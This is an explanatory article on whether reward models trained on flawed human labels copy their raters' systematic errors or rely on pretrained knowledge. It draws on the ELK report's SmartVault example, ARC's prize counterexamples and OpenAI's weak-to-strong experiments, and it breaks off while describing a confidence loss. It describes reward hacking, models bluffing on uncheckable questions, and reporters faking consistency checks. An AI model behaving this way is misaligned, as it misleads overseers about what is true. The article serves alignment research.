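# Do Strong Reward Models Copy Their Raters' Errors or Use Their Own Knowledge?

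## What is a reward model, and what are the two accounts of what it learns?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's outputs by how much people would prefer them. To train it, developers have people, called raters, read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give the picked answer the higher score. Developers then use the scores to train a chatbot or other assistant, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters make mistakes, and researchers disagree about how these mistakes affect a capable reward model. It may learn to predict the raters' choices, including the mistaken ones, or it may score answers using knowledge it had before training on those choices.

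### From language model to reward model

In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Nobody marks this text as true or false, but predicting it well still requires information about the world. For example, a model that can accurately continue a chemistry textbook has learned some chemistry. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means they continue training it on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as following instructions.

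*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides RLHF into three stages: supervised fine-tuning on curated examples, reward model training, and policy optimization. During policy optimization, the assistant (the "policy") writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

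The reward model is a converted language model. Engineers take a pretrained model, called the base model, and replace the part that outputs the next word with a small component, the head, that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a technical report on a family of Nvidia reasoning models, describes a typical example. The developers started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open, instruction-tuned model with 72 billion parameters, added a linear layer as the head, and trained on pairs of answers that people had compared. One pass through the data worked best.

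*OR Else* (2026), a paper about policy training, uses a more extreme design. The base model, a Llama model with about one billion parameters, stayed frozen, and only a head of roughly one million parameters learned from 8,000 pairs. The labels could therefore change only how the head converts the base model's representations into a score, not the representations themselves.

### The loss, worked through for one pair

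Most reward models of this kind train on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It turns two scores into a probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the answer the rater picked and $y^-$ the answer the rater rejected. The reward model is $r_\theta$, with $\theta$ standing for its adjustable parameters, and $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score it gives to answer $y$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

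$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose a user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye. One answer is a correct "no" with a short explanation, and the other is a fluent, confident "yes". The reward model scores them 2.0 and 0.5. If the rater picks the correct answer, the chosen answer's score minus the other's is 1.5, so the model gives that choice a probability of about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the rater picks the wrong answer, the difference is −1.5, the probability is about 0.18 and the loss is about 1.70. Two equal scores would give a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores would not change it.

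The size of the correction also differs. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is $\sigma$ of that difference minus one, so it is −0.18 when the rater is right and −0.82 when the rater is wrong. A label that contradicts the model's current ranking therefore produces a slope about four and a half times as steep as a label that confirms it. The formula gives a contradicting label the same slope whether the rater is correcting the model or is mistaken.

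Some reward models now write out their reasoning before they score. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts reward models that output a single number with generative ones, which give a verdict as text and can analyse both answers first. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia trained a 235-billion-parameter reasoning model as a generative judge, largely on human preference data. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) works through the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. When Wang and colleagues trained both designs from the same small base model on the same labels, the generative one ranked answers much more accurately, but most of its advantage disappeared when its output probabilities were used as rewards to train a policy. Written reasoning gives a model another way to use what it knows, but both designs are still trained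 to match the rater's choice, so mistaken labels are a problem for both.

### Random and systematic error

Raters make both random and systematic errors. A random error, such as accidentally clicking the wrong answer, follows no pattern, so no model could predict it from the text. A systematic error recurs in recognisable cases. For example, a rater who prefers confident-sounding answers tends to choose the wrong answer when it sounds more confident than the right one, and a model that can detect confidence can learn to predict this error.

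Misclicks and a shared taste for confidence have very different effects on the reward model. Suppose raters pick the wrong answer in a share $q$ of a large number of comparisons like the one about the Great Wall. The average loss is lowest when the correct answer outscores the wrong one by $\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. If misclicks spoil 10 per cent of the labels, the best gap is log 9, or about 2.2 points in favour of the correct answer. The misclicks shrink the gap, but the reward model still ranks the pair correctly. If a taste for confidence leads raters to the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time, the best gap is about −0.85, so the reward model that fits the labels best scores the wrong answer higher. If only a minority of raters shared this habit, the gap would narrow but not reverse.

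More data reduces the effect of misclicks but not of a habit the raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stress and strain can shift raters' preferences, though this has yet to be tested. They argue that if a shift persistently pushes judgments one way, it survives averaging even when the raters work independently. Checking whether raters agree won't catch the shift either if the same working conditions have affected them all.

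The amount of error in real datasets is hard to measure. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a tool for finding suspect labels on five public preference datasets. It flagged 1.4 per cent of the labels in one dataset and 48 per cent in another. Nobody has confirmed that these labels are mistakes, and in matters of taste a surprising choice may not be one. Tools of this type also look for labels that break the general pattern, so they are likely to miss an error that most raters share.

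### Two accounts of what the model learns

The calculation above assumes unlimited labels and a model that can fit every kind of case exactly. Real training uses limited data and starts from a base model that already represents a great deal. The dispute is about how far training moves the reward model from that starting point towards the scores that best fit its raters.

On the copying account, training moves the reward model most of the way toward its raters' judgments, including their errors. Where raters err predictably, predicting the error gives a lower loss than giving the right answer, so training favors it. More capable models have this problem more severely because they are better at finding the cues that trigger raters' mistakes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls the extreme case a "human simulator", a model that answers as a human judge would even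 where the human is wrong.

The other account starts from what the model learned in pretraining. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, observe that a model able to write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. If so, raters don't need to teach it what good code is, only to indicate which of the many things it already represents should determine the score. Mostly correct labels may be enough for that. Fitting the raters' particular mistakes would take additional learning, and a short training run may end before that happens. On this view, stronger base models should make better judges, eventually better than the people who labelled their data.

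Burns and colleagues give both possibilities as reasons for an experiment in which small models labelled data for larger ones. Each account can be right in different circumstances, and a model could copy one kind of mistake while overriding another. Evidence that pretraining matters is not enough to establish the second account. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models take on leanings from their base models that have nothing to do with being correct, so a model that departs from its raters' judgments does not necessarily improve on them.

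### Looking where the rater is wrong

When raters are right, the two accounts predict the same verdict. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's judgments. If the engineer made no mistakes on the training examples, a model that predicts correctness and a model that predicts the engineer's judgments both fit the data perfectly. They differ only on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice.

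Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to tell the two accounts apart. If raters get 800 of 1,000 comparisons with known answers right, a reward model that copies them perfectly scores 80 per cent. A model that gets 660 of those 800 right, along with 140 of the 200 that the raters got wrong, also scores 80 per cent, but it has corrected 70 per cent of the raters' errors while the first model has corrected none. To detect this difference, a researcher has to report accuracy separately for the cases where raters erred, which requires ground truth (correct labels established independently of the raters). Ground truth is available for arithmetic and for code with good tests, but not for questions that people cannot check, where a better judge would be most useful.

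Even a wrong verdict on one of those 200 cases does not prove copying. With only two answers to choose from, any mistake the model makes where the rater was wrong will match the rater's choice. The model may have erred because it didn't know the right answer, since a reward model with a weak grasp of algebra will misjudge algebra whoever labels its data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores reward models against checked answers, found that in mathematics the choice of base model mattered far more than the preference data. Reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from a family strong in mathematics, beat reward models ten times larger built on Llama.

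To help separate ignorance from copying, researchers can train a second reward model from the same base model on ground truth. If the second model gets a case right and the one trained on raters' labels gets it wrong, the labels are the likely cause. If both get it wrong, the base model probably lacked the knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this design with a weaker model in place of the rater, and sorts examples into four groups by whether the weaker model and the model trained on ground truth each got them right. The control is imperfect because correct labels may teach the second model things the base model did not know. Ignorance and copying can also occur together. According to the theoretical analysis in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning leads a model that lacks the relevant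 knowledge from pretraining to reproduce its supervisor's systematic errors.

A third kind of failure, reward hacking, arises only when a policy is trained against the reward model's scores. Training samples enormous numbers of answers and reinforces those that score well, so the policy can exploit errors in the reward model and raise its score without writing better answers, as Pan and colleagues describe. Some of these errors may be copied from the raters, so if raters liked confident answers, the policy will become more confident. But the policy may equally exploit a quirk in how the reward model scores some odd kind of text that no rater ever saw. An assistant that has learned to bluff is therefore weak evidence about what its reward model learned from the raters. The reward model's scores on fixed pairs of answers, with the correct choice known in advance, are much better evidence.

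## Why might training on flawed labels produce a model of the rater?

Christiano and colleagues gave the most detailed version of the copying account in a report published in December 2021 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. They ask a question broader than reward models, which is how to train a model to report what it knows, including facts that a person looking at the same evidence would miss. They call this problem eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The main obstacle they found is the human simulator. Their reasons for expecting it also apply, with some changes, to a reward model trained on people's choices.

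### The SmartVault

The running example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the building's complicated machinery well enough to stop thieves, so an AI system operates it. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the forecasts look. Developers train another model to predict these judgments, and the system searches for actions whose forecasts score well.

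The model that predicts people's judgments is effectively a reward model, and it creates the difficulty. Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief swap it for a convincing fake or leave the camera showing a false picture. People judge these cases the same because the forecasts look the same, so the search doesn't favor the actions that protect the diamond. But the predictor has to process the cases differently internally, because it must account for the fake to forecast correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft.

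Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, an extra output head that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Its training examples come from easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell with confidence what happened. They hope that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will also answer correctly in cases that people can't follow. They find this plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has some understanding of the situation and putting it into words may be the most natural way to answer.

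### Two reporters that fit the same labels

To see how the hope could fail, the authors assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show what depends on what and probabilities describe each dependence. Once some variables are known, such as the video and the actions, the rules of probability give the likely values of the others. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space, and none for the diamond's location.

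A direct translator converts the values the predictor has already computed into the human's variables. To locate the diamond, it finds the point in space that holds the diamond and checks which of the human's descriptions covers that point. If the diamond is in the robber's pack, the translator outputs that location, whatever the camera shows.

A human simulator takes only the video and the actions, runs the human's own inference on them, and outputs the conclusion the human would reach. It uses almost nothing else the predictor has worked out. If the fake would fool a person, the simulator outputs that the diamond is safe.

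In the easy training cases, a person watching the video reaches the right conclusion, so with perfect labels the two reporters have the same loss. Which reporter training produces then depends on the training method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions over others that fit equally well. The authors say it is not obvious which reporter gradient descent would find, and they treat that uncertainty as reason enough to look for a better method.

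*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post about the report, argues that a "human simulator" need not aim to please people, though the term can suggest this. A reporter could learn to work out answers for itself in roughly the way people do, and it would still go wrong where people go wrong. Similarly, a reward model that treats confident wording as a mark of quality repeats its raters' error whether or not anything inside it represents a rater.

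### What a mistaken label changes

Errors in the labels favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose that in one training case the fake fools the labeller, who marks the diamond as safe. The direct translator answers "no" and incurs a higher loss, while the human simulator repeats the labeller's mistake and matches the label. In an appendix on data errors, Christiano and colleagues conclude that the direct translator in some sense needs labels with no systematic error.

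Earlier in 2021, Christiano's blog post *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* argued that training will eventually converge on predicting human answers if developers keep collecting labels indefinitely, sometimes make mistakes and take no special steps to handle them. This happens however strongly the training method favours honesty, because the strength of that preference is fixed, while each further predictable error gives a model that predicts human answers a larger advantage.

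Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their answers also predicts the errors. He presents this as a fact about the world the model learns from, not the training method, so a better optimizer would not remove it. His claim is about which function would fit the labels best, not whether a real training run would reach it.

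A wrong label pushes a model towards simulating the rater when the model has the right answer and can also predict that the rater will miss it. A random slip doesn't have this effect, because nothing in the example predicts it. Neither does a mistake that the model shares. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* gives the example of a labeller who counts the chairs in a room and overlooks a hidden one. If the model doesn't know that the chair exists either, its honest answer matches the label, so the label doesn't push it towards simulation. More capable models should more often both know the right answer and foresee the rater's mistake.

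### How many labels would it take?

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how label errors and the amount of data trade off. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, each with a known correct choice. They choose correctly in 800 cases. In 150, they choose wrongly because they follow a rule that a model could learn, such as preferring the more confident answer. In the other 50, they make careless mistakes.

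One reward model, a truth-tracker, always ranks the correct answer higher. It corresponds to the direct translator and matches 80 per cent of the labels. Another, a rater-simulator, ranks answers as the raters would if they never slipped. It matches 95 per cent of the labels but is right in only 850 of the 1,000 cases (85 per cent), made up of the 800 that the raters got right and the 50 in which they slipped.

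Suppose also that each model is calibrated, so that its stated confidence equals the share $p$ of labels it matches. Its average loss per label is then

$$L(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

This comes to about 0.50 nats per label for the truth-tracker and 0.20 for the rater-simulator, so the simulator's figure is about 0.30 nats lower. A nat is the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

Learning the raters' rule also makes a model more complex. A standard way to account for this is to add the length of each model's description to its total loss and prefer the model with the smaller sum. If describing the rule takes an extra 3,000 nats, the rater-simulator has the smaller sum after about 10,000 labels.

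| Labels | Truth-tracker, total cost (nats) | Rater-simulator, total cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 3,199 |
| 10,000 | 5,004 | 4,985 |
| 100,000 | 50,040 | 22,852 |

Cleaner data would delay the crossover, but would eliminate it only if raters made no predictable errors. If the rule misled raters in 15 cases per 1,000 instead of 150, and they made as many slips as before, the saving would shrink to about 0.04 nats per label and the crossover would move to roughly 71,000 labels.

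Gradient descent moves the weights in small steps from their starting values; it does not add up description lengths. One reader of Christiano's post objected that "spending bits" therefore makes little sense for such a process. Christiano approximates gradient descent as fitting the data with a penalty on the squared distance from the initial weights. Under this approximation, the 3,000 nats are best read as a stand-in for how far training has to move the model before it predicts the raters' errors.

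The example also assumes that the simulator is the more complex model. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* assumes the opposite. In its example, with figures that are also made up, both solutions share a world model of a trillion bits. Answering honestly takes another 10,000 bits, because the model needs rules for turning its internal picture into language. Predicting human answers takes only another 1,000, because the world model already contains people and the output head only has to locate them there. With those figures, the simulator needs 9,000 fewer bits even if the raters make no mistakes.

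### From the reporter to the reward model

A reward model differs from the reporter in two ways. First, the reporter answers factual questions, whereas many of the comparisons that raters make are matters of taste. When the reward model is supposed to learn the rater's preference, predicting the rater is success, so the argument applies only to comparisons that have a right answer independent of the rater. Second, the rater and the reward model read the same text, so nothing the reward model sees is hidden from the rater. If the reward model has an advantage, it is that it can check the text better.

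The argument is stronger for reward models because their labels are less reliable than the reporter's. The reporter learns only from cases in which people are confident, and Christiano and colleagues set errors aside for most of their report. They see many promising ways to remove or tolerate errors, and they think a simulator could emerge even from perfect data, so cleaning the labels might not solve the problem. A method that favoured the direct translator on perfect data would also tolerate a small number of errors, though nobody can tell how many until such a method exists.

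They reason that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, training could tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000. They also think that, with enough care, it might be possible to collect a billion labels without a single mistake. Ordinary preference data are far from this standard. The cleanest dataset that Pan and colleagues examined had about 140 suspect labels in 10,000.

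The remedies in the appendix also suit a more careful process. One is to penalize an answer only when a human is confident that an alternative is better, which would exclude the labels that raters produce when they must choose despite being unsure. Another is to train an AI critic to point out how the human might be wrong, and to drop the cases where doubt remains. A third is to search for the few labels that tip training towards the simulator, then discard or recheck them. That could work for rare errors, but a habit that produces 15 per cent of the labels is not rare. The argument from errors, which "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" sets aside, is therefore more pressing for reward models than the argument from a tie.

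### Better labellers

An obvious response is to get labels from somebody who knows more. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person who operates the vault, tries to fool an observer and then labels what really happened. Suppose a human could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing. A reporter that simulates the observer would then give an answer that doesn't match the operator's label, as the designers intended.

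But a reporter could simulate a more thorough human, one who checks all hundred. It would match the operator's labels and still miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands. Using AI assistants to teach people more physics would extend what they can catch but still leave a limit, because the reporter could then simulate the best-informed human that the available computing power can produce. Gradient descent may have given the predictor knowledge that people could reach only with far more resources, even with AI help.

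In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to propose better solutions. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honorable mentions, for $274,000 in all. The prize-winning proposals had survived the counterexamples listed so far but were not necessarily solutions, and ARC published a new counterexample for each winning family.

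Several entrants suggested training on a series of increasingly careful judges, hoping the model would extrapolate to the truth. It might instead extrapolate to a judge who is somewhat better than the best one in the data but still overlooks some kinds of tampering. ARC counts this as a failure because it wants a guarantee. A reward model that extrapolated this way would be better than its raters but wouldn't reliably track the truth, and neither the copying account nor its rival describes that outcome well.

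### Penalties on the simulator

Developers could also leave the labels unchanged and penalise complexity, which might favour a translator over a simulator. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts. Christiano and colleagues give the counterexample of a very large predictor. If it represents the world in atoms, the dictionary entry for "person" becomes enormous, while the size of the simulator depends only on the human, so the simulator is simpler once the dictionary is large enough.

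They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by a few fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The imaginary people in this world see only coarse counts of living cells and think in terms of a few kinds of object. A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its size grows in proportion to the pattern, while the people's rules for how objects behave grow more slowly.

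Penalizing computation time could favor the translator, because a simulator must run human inference on the whole video to answer even one question, whereas a translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. In a very large predictor, however, looking things up is also slow, while human inference need not take any longer. Training could include harder puzzles to slow the simulator down, but neither reporter could solve the hardest ones, such as breaking a cipher. The authors are less sure of this counterexample and leave open the possibility that a clever dataset could make the translator decisively faster.

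A related idea is to penalize a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late. This should discourage the simulator, because only the simulator needs the forecast video, which the predictor computes last. One counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera perfectly and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the human will believe the diamond is safe whether or not the robber goes on to steal it. A reporter penalized for using late results can therefore answer "safe" before the predictor has worked out whether the theft takes place.

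Checks for inconsistency compare answers across many cases. Suppose an action looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. Given that action, the predictor assigns a 49 per cent chance to tampering and a 1 per cent chance to the vault stopping the thief. A human who doesn't understand the action would put both at 1 per cent. The predictor expects the diamond to look safe about half the time, and the simulator splits that half evenly between the two explanations, as a human would. It reports tampering 25 per cent of the time, real safety 25 per cent of the time, and both together only 0.5 per cent of the time. If the two were independent, they would coincide in about 6 per cent of cases. The direct translator's answers would not show this negative correlation, so it can be used to identify the simulator.

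A bad reporter could learn to pass these checks by adjusting its answers. How hard this is depends mostly on what humans believe, not on the size of the predictor, so faking consistency might be easier than translating if the predictor is large enough. The authors call this argument "very far from watertight". This penalty has the most natural counterpart for reward models. A researcher can word the same claim confidently and hesitantly and see whether the ranking changes.

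One prize-winning proposal was to penalize abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. For example, over repeated attempts, a robber might raise a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the movement falls between two frames. A translator's answers barely change from one attempt to the next, while a simulator's answer flips once the screen moves too fast to see. The Alignment Research Center replies that the predictor's internal states may not change smoothly either. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning.

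Other entrants proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors, keeping each step small. ARC links this to a common hope among machine-learning researchers that a model made honest early in training will stay honest because small updates preserve honesty. Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a wholly new way of forecasting alongside the old one. An honest reporter would have to learn to translate the new method all at once, and learning to simulate the human might be easier. The reporter would then likely translate some of the predictor's knowledge and simulate the human on the rest.

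Most of these counterexamples require a predictor whose concepts are so unlike ours that translating between them takes a lot of computation. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" leaves open whether real models are like this. It says that large language models may mostly use human concepts, but may also reason partly in ways that have no short explanation.

### Worst case and typical case

Alex Turner and other alignment researchers object to arguments of this form because the existence of a bad solution is weak evidence that gradient descent will find it, even if that solution would score best. A large network can represent countless functions that fit its training data and fail everywhere else, yet trained networks often generalize well. Training starts from particular weights and stops after a limited number of steps, so it can reach an easily found solution instead of one with a lower final loss.

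The objection is strongest against the argument from a tie, because with perfect labels Christiano and colleagues show only that the simulator is possible. It is weaker when the labels contain systematic errors, because training on them favours the simulator. Even then, this decides the outcome only if training continues long enough. Burns and colleagues did see strong models begin to fit their supervisors' errors as training went on.

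ARC does not dispute that its cases may be rare. Christiano and colleagues concede that no real predictor would be a tidy Bayes net, but they want a method that would work even if one were. They worry that a method that relies on AI being unable to outsmart people could work on human-level systems but break down quickly once AI surpasses people in important domains, with little warning and little time to find a replacement. Their other reason is practical, since researchers can test many ideas on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment.

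The authors are more optimistic than their method might suggest. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 per cent. In an appendix on what they would do with a powerful model and little preparation, they recommend training many different reporters and treating a single report of tampering as an alarm. They think it plausible that this, combined with careful data and several penalties, would work in the more straightforward cases. Their report describes how copying could happen but gives no estimate of how often it does.

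### What pretraining makes cheap

On the rival account, a truth-tracker is easier to learn than in the ELK counterexamples if pretraining has already given the model a sense of what is correct. The model would then have most of the complex dictionary those counterexamples require before it trains on any labels.

The same pretraining makes the rater-simulator easy to specify. People with misconceptions and a weakness for confident prose wrote the text, so a model that predicts it well has to represent what people tend to say and believe. The model may therefore already have a rule like "readers trust a confident answer", in which case training only has to select it. In the illustration above, if pretraining cut the information needed to specify the raters' rule from 3,000 nats to 300, training would start to favor the rater-simulator after about 1,000 labels instead of 10,000.

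In another 2021 post, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano lists this reuse of existing knowledge about people and predictable errors as main reasons for worry. In the ELK report, he and his co-authors call such reuse almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and reporter together. They leave it out of their main argument because a reporter that models humans from scratch is a simpler and more general counterexample. Reuse is the more realistic case for a reward model built from a language model.

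*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* sketches a way to remove the simulator's initial advantage. The model gets two output heads, one meant to answer honestly and one to predict the human's answers, and training searches for a world model in which the two heads agree on a set of carefully checked questions. Few possible world models would contain people who use language correctly, so the 10,000 bits that specify the honest head also help to specify the people. In the best case, this saves as many bits as the honest head uses, and the total is a trillion plus 1,000 bits, the same as for the simulator alone. Christiano expected few of the details to survive. The scheme also removes only the initial advantage, and predictable errors in a large enough dataset would still make training favor the simulator.

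Pretraining thus makes it easier for a reward model both to predict the rater's judgments and to judge what is correct. We can't tell from this argument alone which it helps more, and the answer may differ between topics. If many writers have explained a common mistake, a model has probably learned both the mistake and the correction. But on questions nobody can answer, the pretraining text contains only opinions.

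Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) proposes a test of whether a model reports what it knows. Developers take a model pretrained on English and French text, but without a large set of translations, and train it to answer English questions about the grammar of French sentences and the meanings of their words. On questions about tone, they reward answers only for sounding plausible, as if nobody could check them. Bilingual speakers then test whether the model's answers about tone are accurate. The model must have learned something about tone to predict French, so inaccurate answers would suggest that it is failing to report what it knows.

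He put the chance of a strongly positive result at about 50 per cent. He did not expect models like GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, to learn to tell people what they want to hear, though he thought this would eventually become a severe problem. Today's models are far more capable, so his doubt about GPT-3 gives little reassurance about them. He also worried that the test would be too easy for language models, because honest answers about French, unlike convincing nonsense about it, resemble text they have already seen. A fairer test would use a skill that the pretraining text doesn't cover, for example by having a StarCraft-playing system explain its game without having read about it. He wrote that if models learned to bluff on the questions nobody could check, this would be a real challenge to the most optimistic views of alignment, and that if honest answers carried over to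 those questions, pessimists should start to worry less.

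## What happens when a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels?

Researchers lack ground truth for questions that people cannot judge, so in December 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model in place of the human rater. They trained a much larger model on the small model's labels. The small model made many mistakes, the researchers knew the correct answers, and the larger model was capable of doing better. If the larger model copied its supervisor perfectly, it would be exactly as accurate as the supervisor, but if it relied on its own knowledge, it would do about as well as if the labels had been correct.

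### Three training runs and a ratio

Burns and colleagues fine-tune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on ground truth for half of a dataset. The weak supervisor then labels the other half. On most tasks its labels are probabilities, such as a 0.7 chance that an answer is correct. The researchers fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels alone, and a second copy of the same pretrained model on ground truth. The second copy's accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do when its labels contain no errors.

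The three accuracies give the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor answers 60 per cent of test questions correctly, the student 72 per cent and the ceiling model 90 per cent. The student has recovered 12 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 40 per cent. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly has a PGR of zero. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor, and above 100 per cent if it outperforms the ceiling model.

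All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family. They shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data but differed in size, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a model from this family with roughly GPT-2's ability, not the original GPT-2.

The team ran the experiment on three kinds of task. The first was answering yes-or-no questions, which the team made from 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense, science and the sentiment of a text. They balanced the test sets so that guessing would score 50 per cent. The second was finding the best first move in a chess puzzle, given the moves that led to the position. The third was reward modelling on the comparisons OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. The supervisor's label in this task was its estimated probability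 that one reply was better than the other, and the human rater's choice served as ground truth.

### Better than the supervisor, but below the ceiling

In almost every combination of task and model size, the student outperformed its supervisor. The size of the improvement depended heavily on the task.

| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student | Most helpful change |
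|---|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% when the models are close in size | PGR falls | Intermediate supervisors |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | PGR stays low | Generative fine-tuning |

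Weak labels can also make a strong model worse at chess puzzles. The pretraining data included games by fairly strong players, so the large models could already find good moves. Some students trained on labels from much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same base model did without fine-tuning.

Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by using a series of increasingly large models. The smallest labelled puzzles for a somewhat larger one, which labelled new puzzles for the next, until the largest model learned from a supervisor close to its own level. The same method brought only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling, where PGR had not fallen as the gap between supervisor and student widened.

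The effect also appeared outside language models. Burns and colleagues took DINO, an image model pretrained without labels, and trained a simple classifier on its internal features using labels from AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier. They report a PGR of roughly 40 to 60 per cent.

### Evidence of copying

Real training stops long before a student reproduces its supervisor exactly, but Burns and colleagues saw students moving in that direction. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy on ground truth often rose at first and then fell, well before it had finished its first pass through the data. The decline came from learning patterns in the supervisor's errors that carried over to new examples, not from memorising particular examples, because the student had not yet seen any example twice.

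The researchers estimated how much this late decline in accuracy lowered PGR by stopping each run at its most accurate point, which they could find only by checking against ground truth. Stopping there raised PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling and 15 points on language tasks. A developer without ground truth could stop when agreement with the weak labels peaks, but on language tasks this gave a PGR about 10 points lower than stopping at the most accurate point. Even stopping at that point would leave reward modelling at a PGR of around 15 per cent, so the late decline accounts for only a small part of the shortfall.

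Agreement between student and supervisor provides further evidence. Suppose a supervisor gets 700 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right and its student gives the same answer on 800. At most 700 of those answers can be correct, so the two models share at least 100 mistakes. A student that was right 80 per cent of the time, with errors unrelated to the supervisor's, would match it on only about 620 questions. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was consistently high on all three kinds of task, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Some shared mistakes may come from questions that are hard for both models, so the overlap is an upper limit on how many errors the student copied.

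### Larger students copied less

Burns and colleagues found that larger student models agreed with their supervisor less often than smaller ones did on the questions the supervisor got wrong. This held for both language tasks and reward modelling, even though the larger models had more capacity to fit the labels. If more capable models reproduced more of a supervisor's mistakes because they were better at finding the patterns behind them, agreement would have risen with model size.

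"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggests that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models when fine-tuning data are limited. But larger students also know more, which would by itself reduce the number of mistakes they share with the supervisor, so the decline in shared mistakes doesn't prove that larger models resist bad labels. It does show that, across the model sizes and amounts of data tested, any increase in the ability to imitate had less effect than the increase in knowledge. The paper warns that human errors may be easier to fit than those of a small model.

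### Training the student to trust itself

To discourage copying, Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for standing by its own predictions:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer to question $x$ is "yes", and $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's. The function $\hat f_t(x)$ rounds the student's prediction to 1 if it exceeds a threshold $t$ and to 0 otherwise. The researchers set the threshold so that half of each batch rounds to 1, which matches their balanced datasets. CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for fitting one probability to another, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight the loss gives to the student's own rounded prediction.

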